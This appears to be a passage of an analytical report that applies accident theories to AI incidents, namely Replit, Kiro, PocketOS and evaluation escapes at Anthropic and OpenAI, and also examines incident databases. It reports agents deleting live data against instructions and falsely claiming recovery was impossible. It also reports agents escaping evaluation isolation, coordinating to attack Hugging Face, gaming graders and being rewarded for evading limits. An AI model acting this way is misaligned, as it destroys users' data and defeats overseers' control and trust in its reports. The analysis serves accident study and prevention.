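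In his later account on SaaStr, he says the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to Tom's Hardware, those figures came from the agent's admission. The agent also wrote that it had run the command "db:push" after the database "appeared empty". A command with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the app's code, which can delete data.

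The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he posted that Replit's rollback function had worked, so his main loss was time. The Stack points out that Replit had already written in its quick-start guide that a rollback would reverse database changes. Lemkin had believed the agent, and he told Fortune (2025) that he would challenge such a claim in future.

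Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted live data, and called this "unacceptable". He announced separate databases for development and live use, easier recovery from backups, and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without letting it change anything. He attributed the false statement about recovery to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV. Replit doesn't appear to have published the post-mortem.

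### The missing defences

The most important missing defence was a separate database for development. Replit used one database for both developing the app and storing its live data, and Lemkin wrote that this possibility had never occurred to him. The agent also had permission to run destructive commands on that database, and nothing forced it to get a person's confirmation first.

Replit used a shared database because it made changes simpler, but this created risks when users deployed their apps, according to a summary of Thom in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. Under the new arrangement, developers have to move changes into the live database themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

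Replit may have recognised the weakness before July. An undated Replit announcement, which survives in a third party's summary, lists separate databases among its new safety features. It also describes a security scanner, so it may belong to the same launch as the security centre that Replit (2025) introduced in release notes on 16 May. If the announcement dates from May, Replit knew two months before the deletion that sharing a database was risky and had started work on a fix. The date is too uncertain for the announcement to count as a documented warning.

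The deletion was still a latent-condition accident. One bad command during ordinary development was enough to reach the live data, and Lemkin already knew that the agent was ignoring his freezes. Two facts could support calling it a system accident: the shared database surprised him, and the agent's false statement nearly stopped him from recovering the data. But Replit's engineers knew how the database worked, and the deletion didn't depend on the false statement.

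### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission limit

An instruction in a prompt is text that the model processes along with the rest of the conversation. It makes a forbidden command less likely, but no other program checks whether the model follows it. A permission limit is enforced outside the model, so if the agent's account has no right to delete live data, the database rejects any command to delete it.

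Even a fairly reliable instruction will eventually fail if an agent has enough chances to break it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has 100 chances a day to break a freeze and complies 499 times out of 500. Over nine days, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.998⁹⁰⁰, or about 83 per cent.

Repeating an instruction gives less protection than the number of repetitions suggests. Lemkin said he had given eleven warnings in capital letters. If each had been an independent defence that failed half the time, all eleven would have failed together only once in 2,048 attempts. But the same model processed all of them, so whatever made the first ineffective probably weakened the others too, like slices with holes in much the same place in Reason's Swiss cheese model.

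A confirmation step that the software enforces is stronger than an instruction, but it depends on someone reading the request. The loan officer who approved ninety refusals a day would probably have approved a request to delete a database too. Permission limits also prevent useful work, since an agent that can't change a database can't repair one. They can fail too, as they did when OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July 2026. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that software developers should never rely on AI guardrails alone and recommended the controls that professional programmers already use.

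Separate databases protect the data, but they don't stop an agent from rewriting the app's code during a freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a code freeze, and said the agent broke another one seconds after he posted.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Permission limits don't protect systems that people have allowed an agent to change. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to The Standard's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The reported harm was lost service rather than lost data.

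In a public statement, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

Amazon and the employees who spoke to the Financial Times agree on most of what went wrong. In the article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that AI tools received the same permissions as their users, and that the engineers had not needed a colleague's approval, which is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

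Amazon and Gizmodo disagree about which cause to name. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error, but an AI agent did. Both statements are true, but neither shows whether using an agent made the outage more likely.

That depends on how often agents and people make such mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer with excessive permissions wrongly deletes a live environment once in 10,000 repairs, and an agent with the same permissions does so once in 1,000. Giving the repairs to the agent would cause ten times as many outages on average, but Amazon could still say that either might make the mistake. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public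 statement gives no rates.

"User error" is also a misleading name for a misconfigured permission, because it suggests an active failure by the engineer, whereas an overly broad permission is a latent condition. By both sides' accounts, the interruption was a latent-condition accident, because the engineers let an agent with excessive permissions work on a live system without a second approval. One of the newspaper's sources called the outages "entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, but the source said so afterwards, so it wasn't a warning.

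The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two replies could both be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, but the company has not explained it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent erased the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

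The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credentials problem. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the agent tried to fix the problem by using an access token, a kind of digital key, to send a command to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The token was meant for a narrow purpose but gave broad powers. The command deleted a storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the most recent copy elsewhere was months old.

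Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes Crane's complaint that Railway's system did not ask for confirmation or distinguish test data from live data. It also quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Accounts of the agent's instructions differ. Business Today reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", but the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

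PocketOS is closer to a system accident than Replit was. While trying to repair a test system, the agent reached the live data through a token created for another purpose, and the backups were lost too because they were on the same volume. Crane apparently didn't expect the token to be that powerful, and the deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to intervene. But keeping backups on the same volume as the original data is an obvious danger, and someone accepted it, so PocketOS is provisionally a mixed case. If Railway's customers had already complained that its tokens were too powerful and could delete live data, it would be a latent-condition accident.

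| Question | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Replit let its agent work on a database that also held live data | Engineers let Kiro act without a second approval | Railway kept backups on the same volume as the data |
| Warning | Lemkin's experience of ignored freezes; Replit's earlier announcement is undated | Missing | Missing |
| Combination | One command in ordinary development was enough | Excessive permissions and one bad action were enough | A credential problem, a broad token and shared storage |
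| Understanding | Yes for Replit's engineers, but not for Lemkin | Missing | Apparently not before the deletion |
| Slack | None before the deletion, enough to recover afterwards | Missing | Nine seconds |

### What kind of failure is an agent's action?

An agent's destructive command is an active failure, like the loan model's wrong refusals, if the term can cover machines as well as people. Reason's advice to look for tiredness or poor training behind a slip is hard to apply to an agent, but an investigator can examine the agent's permissions, its instructions and the information it received. Replit's failure to give its agent the documents on recovery is a reasonable equivalent of poor training.

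In Perrow's terms, the Replit deletion was a component-failure accident, because the agent issued a bad command that directly caused the data loss. The agent's false statement about recovery has a precedent at Three Mile Island, where a signal indicated that an open valve was closed. The main difference is that an agent can produce detailed, plausible explanations rather than a single wrong reading.

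PocketOS is harder to fit into either theory. Perrow treated the connections between parts as a property of the plant, which an engineer could in principle trace before an accident. An agent with a powerful token can make new connections while it works, so a map of the system drawn beforehand might not show the path it takes. An agent's permissions therefore affect how complex a system is as well as how much damage one error can do, though this doesn't require a third kind of accident.

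### Explanations without logs

The agents' apologies are poor evidence of why they acted. A model can often report which commands appear in its conversation, but its account of its motives is text generated after the fact. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated the word. Tom's Hardware quotes one of Lemkin's questions, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" Such a question invites agreement, and GPT-4o's sycophancy showed how readily a model can agree with its user.

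The command history might reveal a different sequence of events. If the database was already empty when the agent ran "db:push", as its message suggests, something else had deleted the data earlier. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted live data but didn't say which command did it. Outsiders can't check the sequence, but the classification would probably be the same, because the agent could reach live data either way.

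The human accounts have weaknesses too. Lemkin wrote on SaaStr that his eleven warnings were about the code freeze, but The Register quotes him mentioning them after a complaint that the agent had invented a database of 4,000 fictional people. He may have given warnings about both. Crane said he had contacted lawyers, so he has a reason to emphasise the faults of Cursor and Railway over his own company's handling of the token. Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service it interrupted, and the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. According to TechRadar, AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it. That report could show who set the engineer's permissions and whether anyone had objected before December.

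## Incident reports on the AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

Amazon never released its report on Kiro, but Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed accounts of two more serious sets of events. In 2026, agents that the two companies were evaluating got past their isolation and entered the systems of real organisations. The evaluations measured how well the models could break into computers, so both companies had left out some of the safeguards they use in their products and relied on isolation to prevent harm. Anthropic's incidents look like a mistake in setting up the evaluations, while OpenAI's looks much more like an unplanned interaction, so a useful classification test should be able to distinguish them.

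### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records, and on 30 July it announced the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. A model had entered an outside organisation's systems in six runs. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

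Irregular, a company that helps developers evaluate their models, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The internet connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another incident affected 15 real systems.

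The earliest incidents date from April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Once Anthropic started its review, it found all three incidents within a day. Staff knew what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure, which made the search easier. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped.

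The open connection was common to all three incidents, although the models, exercises and coincidences differed. In one, the fictional company in the exercise happened to share its name with a real website. Over many thousands of runs, some coincidence was likely, so the harm may not have needed an unlucky combination, even though it occurred in only six of 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500). That rate could also be misleading, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had an open connection. If only a few hundred did, harm was fairly common among them.

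The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

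Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. That explanation suits the company, but it is convincing for a model that mistook real systems for simulated ones, because Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the systems were real.

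Anthropic also says it is following a "blameless postmortem culture", which means looking for faults in the process instead of culprits. This encourages people to report mistakes, but it leaves the decision question only partly answered, since Anthropic doesn't say who arranged the network settings or what each company thought the other had agreed to. Irregular is investigating separately and may describe the misunderstanding differently.

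In July, Anthropic was also discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings from it. On 5 November it released a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, but that is separate from its work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

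### Can a supplier be a common latent condition?

A supplier's mistake can weaken several customers' defences at once. If another developer had tested its models in Irregular's environments under the same misunderstanding, its tests would also have lacked isolation, and it would have had no more reason than Anthropic to suspect a problem. The two incidents would then seem to be separate mistakes, although they had the same cause.

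To show this, an investigator would need evidence that the same setting or agreement was at fault in each case. Having the same supplier isn't enough, because another customer might have asked for different settings or checked the connection before starting.

Anthropic's three incidents all depended on one open connection, so they are closer to one piece of evidence for Reason's account than to three. The same would be true of incidents at several developers if they all depended on one supplier's error.

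### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of it between 11 and 13 July 2026 while they were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had its own isolated virtual computer. But OpenAI had connected these computers to one internal service that supplied software packages, so that agents could install packages without contacting the internet directly.

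OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI meant to keep separate, communicated through the shared service, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Most ran on an unreleased research model and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

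According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

### Warnings before the attack

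Agents had been communicating in this way since May. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent doing so, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. In its public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know about the agents' communication or understand its significance.

A stronger warning came on 27 June, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation. They found agents using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the service, and responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and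 resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but agents were communicating again by the next day.

The June discovery comes much closer to meeting the test for a warning than the May observation does. Two weeks before the attack, people who could advise stopping the evaluation had identified both the communication and the weak isolation. In its public summary, OpenAI mentions the May signs but omits the June advice. It also concedes there that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have".

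OpenAI's decision to restart on 7 July is therefore the most important upstream decision. The obvious alternative was to wait until someone had explained why the agents were communicating. Weeks of odd behaviour without outside harm may have made the risk seem normal, as Barkett and colleagues would expect, but OpenAI hasn't published its reasons for approving the restart.

### Monitoring, impossible tasks and training

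OpenAI also had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It was already applying this to many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved its monitors by studying this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the one on 27 June did not lead anyone to stop the run.

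Many of the tasks were themselves a problem because no OpenAI model had ever solved them. These unsolved tasks numbered 198 of the 898 (22 per cent), but made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700)). The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something forbidden.

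Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. If that applied to OpenAI's set, about 270 to 360 tasks would be impossible to solve as intended, which is more than the 198 that its models had never solved. Either the estimate is too high for this set or models had sometimes found the right answer by cheating. OpenAI's grader would not have detected this cheating, because it checked the answer, not how the agent obtained it.

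When OpenAI reviewed old training runs after the attack, it found that training had also rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their tasks, and that they did so more often as training went on. OpenAI had long known that models cheat, but it discovered several of these tricks only in the review. This weakness is more like the lender's hidden dependence between models than its ignored memo. Under the test, it helps to explain why nobody anticipated the attack, but it isn't a danger that someone knowingly accepted.

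### How separate agents became a group

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and messages from other agents. But by July, some of its staff had seen agents communicating and getting past their isolation, so parts of the combination were no longer unexpected.

The agents' effect on one another is still good evidence for Perrow's account. OpenAI had trained its models to work together when given a tool for doing so, and it thinks this behaviour carried over to agents without one. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then went ahead after another agent approved it. Others refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established in the group joined the attack.

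The shared service connected parts that were supposed to be independent, as the shared supplies did in Perrow's chemical plants. OpenAI had installed it partly as a safeguard, to keep agents off the open internet.

Communication between agents can greatly increase the number that escape without making it more likely that any will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its isolation. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent, whether or not the agents can communicate. If they can't, an average of 1.2 get out. If the first to succeed tells all the others, the average is about 840.

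Real agents can also combine partial discoveries, which makes success more likely. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. But Anthropic's models entered outside systems without help from other agents once the connection was open. The interaction among OpenAI's agents therefore explains the scale of the attack better than it explains why any agent got out.

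### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI and the outside researchers mostly agree on how the incident happened. Both describe agents that had impossible tasks, found each other through the shared service and pooled their work. They disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report said the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim.

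The timing supports the outside researchers' account. Each task had a secret answer that an agent had to produce as proof of success. The agents started communicating on 8 July and within hours had worked out how to produce these answers without doing the tasks. A search for answers therefore can't easily explain why hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. They apparently believed the grader would also check how they had obtained an answer, and hoped to find clues about how to deceive it.

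OpenAI's public summary partly supports this. It lists the search for solutions as a primary driver, but adds that many agents were still attacking days after they had found the correct answer, because of what they believed about the grader. The disagreement is therefore partly about emphasis, and both motives may have been present at different stages.

OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that the grader would check their method, because they had read a published description of ExploitGym that included such a check and their instructions said that other approaches would fail. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks. Anthropic also gave its models false information about their test by stating in the instructions that they had no internet access. In both cases, the developer could have corrected the error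 by comparing its instructions with the system it was running.

If the agents had only been looking for answers, the attack would be a larger version of a familiar kind of cheating. Under the outside researchers' explanation, the attack was harder to foresee, because someone would have had to predict that agents would attack another company to defeat a check that didn't exist.

This evidence about motives has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They also couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and drew on their findings for its own report, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

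The researchers' seven questions covered matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and collaboration, but not who had approved the restart. Almost everything known about upstream decisions comes from OpenAI itself. The What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find principle usually favours latent conditions, but here the independent inquiry was set up to find interactions.

### Applying the test

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
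|---|---|---|
| Decision | Anthropic ran the evaluations without checking the connection; who arranged the settings is missing | OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July without its monitoring software |
| Warning | Missing | Yes for the communication and weak isolation; none known for a joint attack on another company |
| Combination | An open connection was enough in ordinary testing, though harm was rare | Impossible tasks, weak isolation and agents' influence on one another |
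| Understanding | Yes, from the transcripts | Partly; responders saw the communication but not what it could lead to |
| Slack | Months to find the problem, but nobody was watching the runs | More than two days before the attack, also with nobody watching |

Anthropic's three incidents were latent-condition accidents. The open internet connection left real organisations exposed whenever an agent searched for a target, and a check beforehand would have revealed that connection. This classification would be more certain if Anthropic or Irregular published what they had agreed about internet access.

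The OpenAI incident is a mixed case. OpenAI restarted the evaluations after its responders had seen agents communicate and take control of the shared service, an obvious danger. But nobody seems to have expected hundreds of agents with separate tasks to adopt a common aim and attack another company. The warnings before Three Mile Island were similarly incomplete.

There was time to intervene, which counts against calling the incident a pure system accident. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has explained why, though Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down. OpenAI didn't begin deliberately stopping the evaluations until a week later.

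The classification would change to a latent-condition accident if one agent alone would have done comparable damage. OpenAI could investigate this by repeating the evaluation in a sealed copy of its network, with and without a way for agents to communicate. It would first have to reactivate the research model, which it has encrypted and withdrawn even from its own researchers.

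## What counts of many failures show: outage logs and incident databases

The attack on Hugging Face and the other failures discussed so far became known because they were serious or strange, so they are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. Companies that run AI services keep logs of ordinary outages, and several organisations collect public reports of AI failures in databases. These records cover hundreds or thousands of events, which in principle is enough to compare how often latent-condition accidents and system accidents occur in them. But their creators mostly wanted to know which part to fix or who was harmed, and sorted the events accordingly.

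### Outages in one Google pipeline

A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, trains models on it and deploys them. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest pipelines. They asked whether each outage involved machine learning, and whether it arose because the pipeline runs across many computers that must coordinate. Most outages had little to do with machine learning and more to do with coordination.

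The counts come from later accounts of their work. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022), a set of lecture notes, reports 96 outages over about 15 years. Of these, 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning, and the other 36, or 37.5 per cent, had causes that were. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a talk by a colleague at Google, classes 30 per cent as "inherent to ML" and 40 per cent as inherent to distributed systems. The difference in wording may explain the gap, since a cause can be related to machine learning without being inherent to it. On either figure, about a third of the outages were specific to machine learning.

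This share doesn't help choose between Reason's and Perrow's accounts, because both kinds of accident can happen with or without machine learning. McGlohon's list of the usual causes includes both badly checked updates and unexpected interactions between systems, but gives no figures for either.

Outage logs also probably understate the share of machine-learning failures, because they contain only what somebody noticed. Huyen points out that a translation service that returns nothing sets off an alarm, but one that returns wrong translations may not, since its users don't know the right ones. She adds that much of what looks like a change in the outside world is an internal error, such as a program filling in missing values wrongly. The lender's blank incomes would be an example, and its staff might have spent days trying to explain an apparent sudden drop in applicants' incomes.

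Sometimes even the operators can't say what happened. In *Nothing to Recommend It*, a talk about a machine-learning outage, Underwood (2021) says the timeline was unclear and so, "as with many outages", was the cause. Anyone adding such an outage to a table of causes has to guess or leave the entry blank.

The Google study is also old. Its pipeline predates today's chatbots and agents, and Huyen expected the share of ordinary software failures to fall as tools for running models improved.

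### The first cause in the summary

An inference service runs trained models to answer customers' requests. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed all 156 high-severity incidents in a large Microsoft service between April and June 2025. They had access to internal post-mortems as well as logs, and sorted the incidents into four categories:

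| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common problem in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the program that runs the model | 94 | 60% | Timeouts (40%) |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Wrongly configured deployment templates (26%) |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing headers, the labels attached to a request (81%) |
| Operations, such as alerts and updates | 6 | 4% | Trouble during an update (33%) |

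Each incident went into one category. If several factors had contributed, the engineers chose whichever appeared earliest in the incident's written summary.

Under this rule, the lender's three-updates case could go into any of three categories, depending on which team wrote the summary. The web team would probably begin with the empty income boxes, while the data team might begin with the zeros and the lending team with the automatic refusals. None of the three categories is for interactions. Microsoft's table would look the same whether none or all of the 156 incidents had needed a combination of failures.

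The first thing listed in a summary may also be a symptom. A timeout means only that an answer took too long. In one of the study's examples, requests timed out at the front end of the service, but the machines behind it went on to complete them successfully. The failure was a small interaction between two parts built on different assumptions about how long a task should take.

Upstream decisions are equally hard to see. Wrong headers and templates account for about 28 incidents, or 18 per cent, and somebody presumably got a setting wrong in each. The categories don't show who approved the setting or whether anyone had objected. A shortage of computing capacity could come from a manager's decision to buy too few chips. But the rulebook puts "compute capacity constraints" under infrastructure and "resource exhaustion" under the engine, so incidents caused by one such decision could fall into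 two categories.

To check their labels, the engineers classified 31 of the incidents a second time and got the same answer for about 90 per cent. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who assigned labels at random in the study's proportions would agree about 43 per cent of the time, mainly because 60 per cent of the incidents are in one category. Agreement on 29 of the 31 incidents would then give a chance-corrected score of (0.935 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or about 0.89. This is a very good score, but it shows only that engineers can consistently find the first cause in a summary, not that the first cause mattered most or that they would agree on whether an incident was a system accident.

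Ranganathan and colleagues similarly recorded only the first remedy that worked for each incident. A second remedy would have suggested that the incident had a second cause.

Their figures on how failures spread and ended are more relevant to Perrow's theory than their categories are. All but six of the 156 incidents affected a single endpoint, an address at which customers reach a model. In 75 incidents, or 48 per cent, the staff only watched until the problem went away. Failures in this service therefore seldom spread beyond one endpoint, which suggests that the endpoints are fairly loosely coupled. The figures do not cover interactions inside an endpoint, and customers whose requests failed while the staff waited had no such slack.

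### Two overlapping failures

One of the Microsoft case studies describes a failure with several causes. Bursts of traffic overloaded models that handle images and reasoning. The service also had a poor balance of graphics processors and ordinary processors, was running low on working memory, and received some requests with unusually high sampling settings, which control how a model generates an answer. It began rejecting requests or timing out.

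On the decision question, someone must have chosen the number of processors and left the sampling settings without a strict enough limit, but the study gives no names or dates and mentions no earlier warning. The combination question is open because any one of the causes might have been enough in a large enough burst. The engineers introduced limits on waiting requests, changed the number of processors and restricted the sampling settings, but the study doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't show what the staff understood during the overload or how much time they had to stop it. The case is undetermined, although the study's own method would give it a single cause.

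Overlapping faults can also hide one another. In September 2025 Anthropic published a post-mortem of three infrastructure faults that were hard to diagnose because they overlapped. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, cites Anthropic's problems that year as an example of a machine-learning failure that continued quietly for weeks.

This case fits Perrow's account on the understanding question, since engineers facing three faults at once could easily mistake the effects of one for those of another. It doesn't fit on the slack question, because engineers had weeks to intervene, so this was not a clear system accident. To answer the combination question, an investigator has to separate what caused the harm from what hid its cause. If each fault would have spoiled some answers by itself, the overlap explains why the repair took so long but not why the answers were bad. The investigator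 would then have to ask the decision and warning questions separately for each fault, because a warning about one would not have covered the others.

A table that allows one cause per incident can't show the overlap that made diagnosis difficult. It would have to list either three apparently unrelated failures or one failure with two of its causes left out.

### What public databases record about cause

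The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection. It accepts reports from the public, mostly links to news stories, and groups those about the same event. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) cites a count of 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026, about four reports per incident. Editors nearly always fill in the fields for the date, the system, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. None of these fields records the cause, although the written description may mention it.

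The database records causes in optional sets of labels. One set, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), links a system's purpose and technology to a technical reason for the failure, such as too little training data. Labelers mark the reason as known or potential, which is sensible when the only evidence is a short news story. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which reclassifies the database's incidents, has three causal fields for whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether the cause arose before or after deployment.

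*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of these sets of labels to the whole database. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries have only the basic fields, so fewer than half can have a GMF cause. Anyone counting those causes would first need to know why editors labelled some incidents and not others.

*The Agent Incident Registry* is newer and more specialised. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 candidate records about AI agents and merged duplicates, leaving 487, each with a source and a supporting quotation. The registry's labels distinguish cases where an agent acted from cases where a person acted on its output, and actual harm from a demonstration that harm was possible.

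The table compares these collections with a reporting form that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed. The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which automatically groups news stories.

| Collection or form | Information about cause | Interaction among parts | Organisational decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, basic fields | Only in the written description | No field | No field |
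| GMF labels | Technical reasons, known or potential | No separate field | No field |
| MIT tracker | Person or AI, intention, timing | No field | No field, though timing separates causes before and after deployment |
| OECD monitor | Mainly harm, severity, place and people affected | No field | No field |
| OECD reporting form | Direct or contributing cause; faults in data, model or system | Asks whether several systems interacted | Partly, through human error and misuse |
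| Agent Incident Registry | Trigger, agent's role and mechanism | A code for cascading failures | No field |

The registry's code for cascading failures does not single out system accidents, because it covers any fault that spreads beyond its origin to other agents, sessions or workflows. A fault can spread predictably, as when a dam bursts and floods the valley below, and Perrow would call that a component-failure accident.

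The registry at least allows more than one mechanism per record. Of the 451 records to which its security codes apply, 350 (78 per cent) have two or more codes. The codes overlap, so two codes don't necessarily mean that two mechanisms interacted. For example, a record of an attacker tricking an agent into misusing a tool could receive one code for the trick and another for the misuse.

For an analyst following Reason, the registry's weakest part is its evidence on defences. For 390 of the 487 records (80 per cent), the sources don't show whether the safeguards worked, so the analyst can't trace how a series of defences failed in those cases.

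### Why the counts can't give the proportion

Even a database with perfect fields would contain the wrong sample for this purpose. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combines three collections into 9,705 articles about AI incidents. All three rely on the news media, and they define incidents differently. Press coverage is a reasonable source for studying how organisations respond to failures, which was the paper's aim. It is much less reliable for studying causes, because reporters usually have no access to a company's memos or logs, and adding more articles doesn't fix that.

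News coverage can make system accidents seem more or less common than they are. Suppose there are 900 latent-condition accidents and 100 system accidents, so the true share of system accidents is 10 per cent, and newspapers report one in ten of the latent-condition accidents. If they report four in ten system accidents because editors like strange stories, a database of news reports will contain 90 latent-condition accidents and 40 system accidents, and the share will be 31 per cent. If they report only one in 50 system accidents because engineers usually fix them the same day, the database will contain 90 and 2, and the share will be 2 per cent. These reporting rates are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

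The Agent Incident Registry shows how large such effects can be. Someone suffered actual harm in 184 of its records, or 38 per cent. But 285 records come from researchers' demonstrations or from people who found and reported a weakness, and only five of those involved actual harm. The 38 per cent therefore mainly reflects how many security researchers publish their work. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, the share with actual harm was 24 per cent. It rose to 40 per cent when Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources. One security research site had supplied 75 of the 336, none with actual harm.

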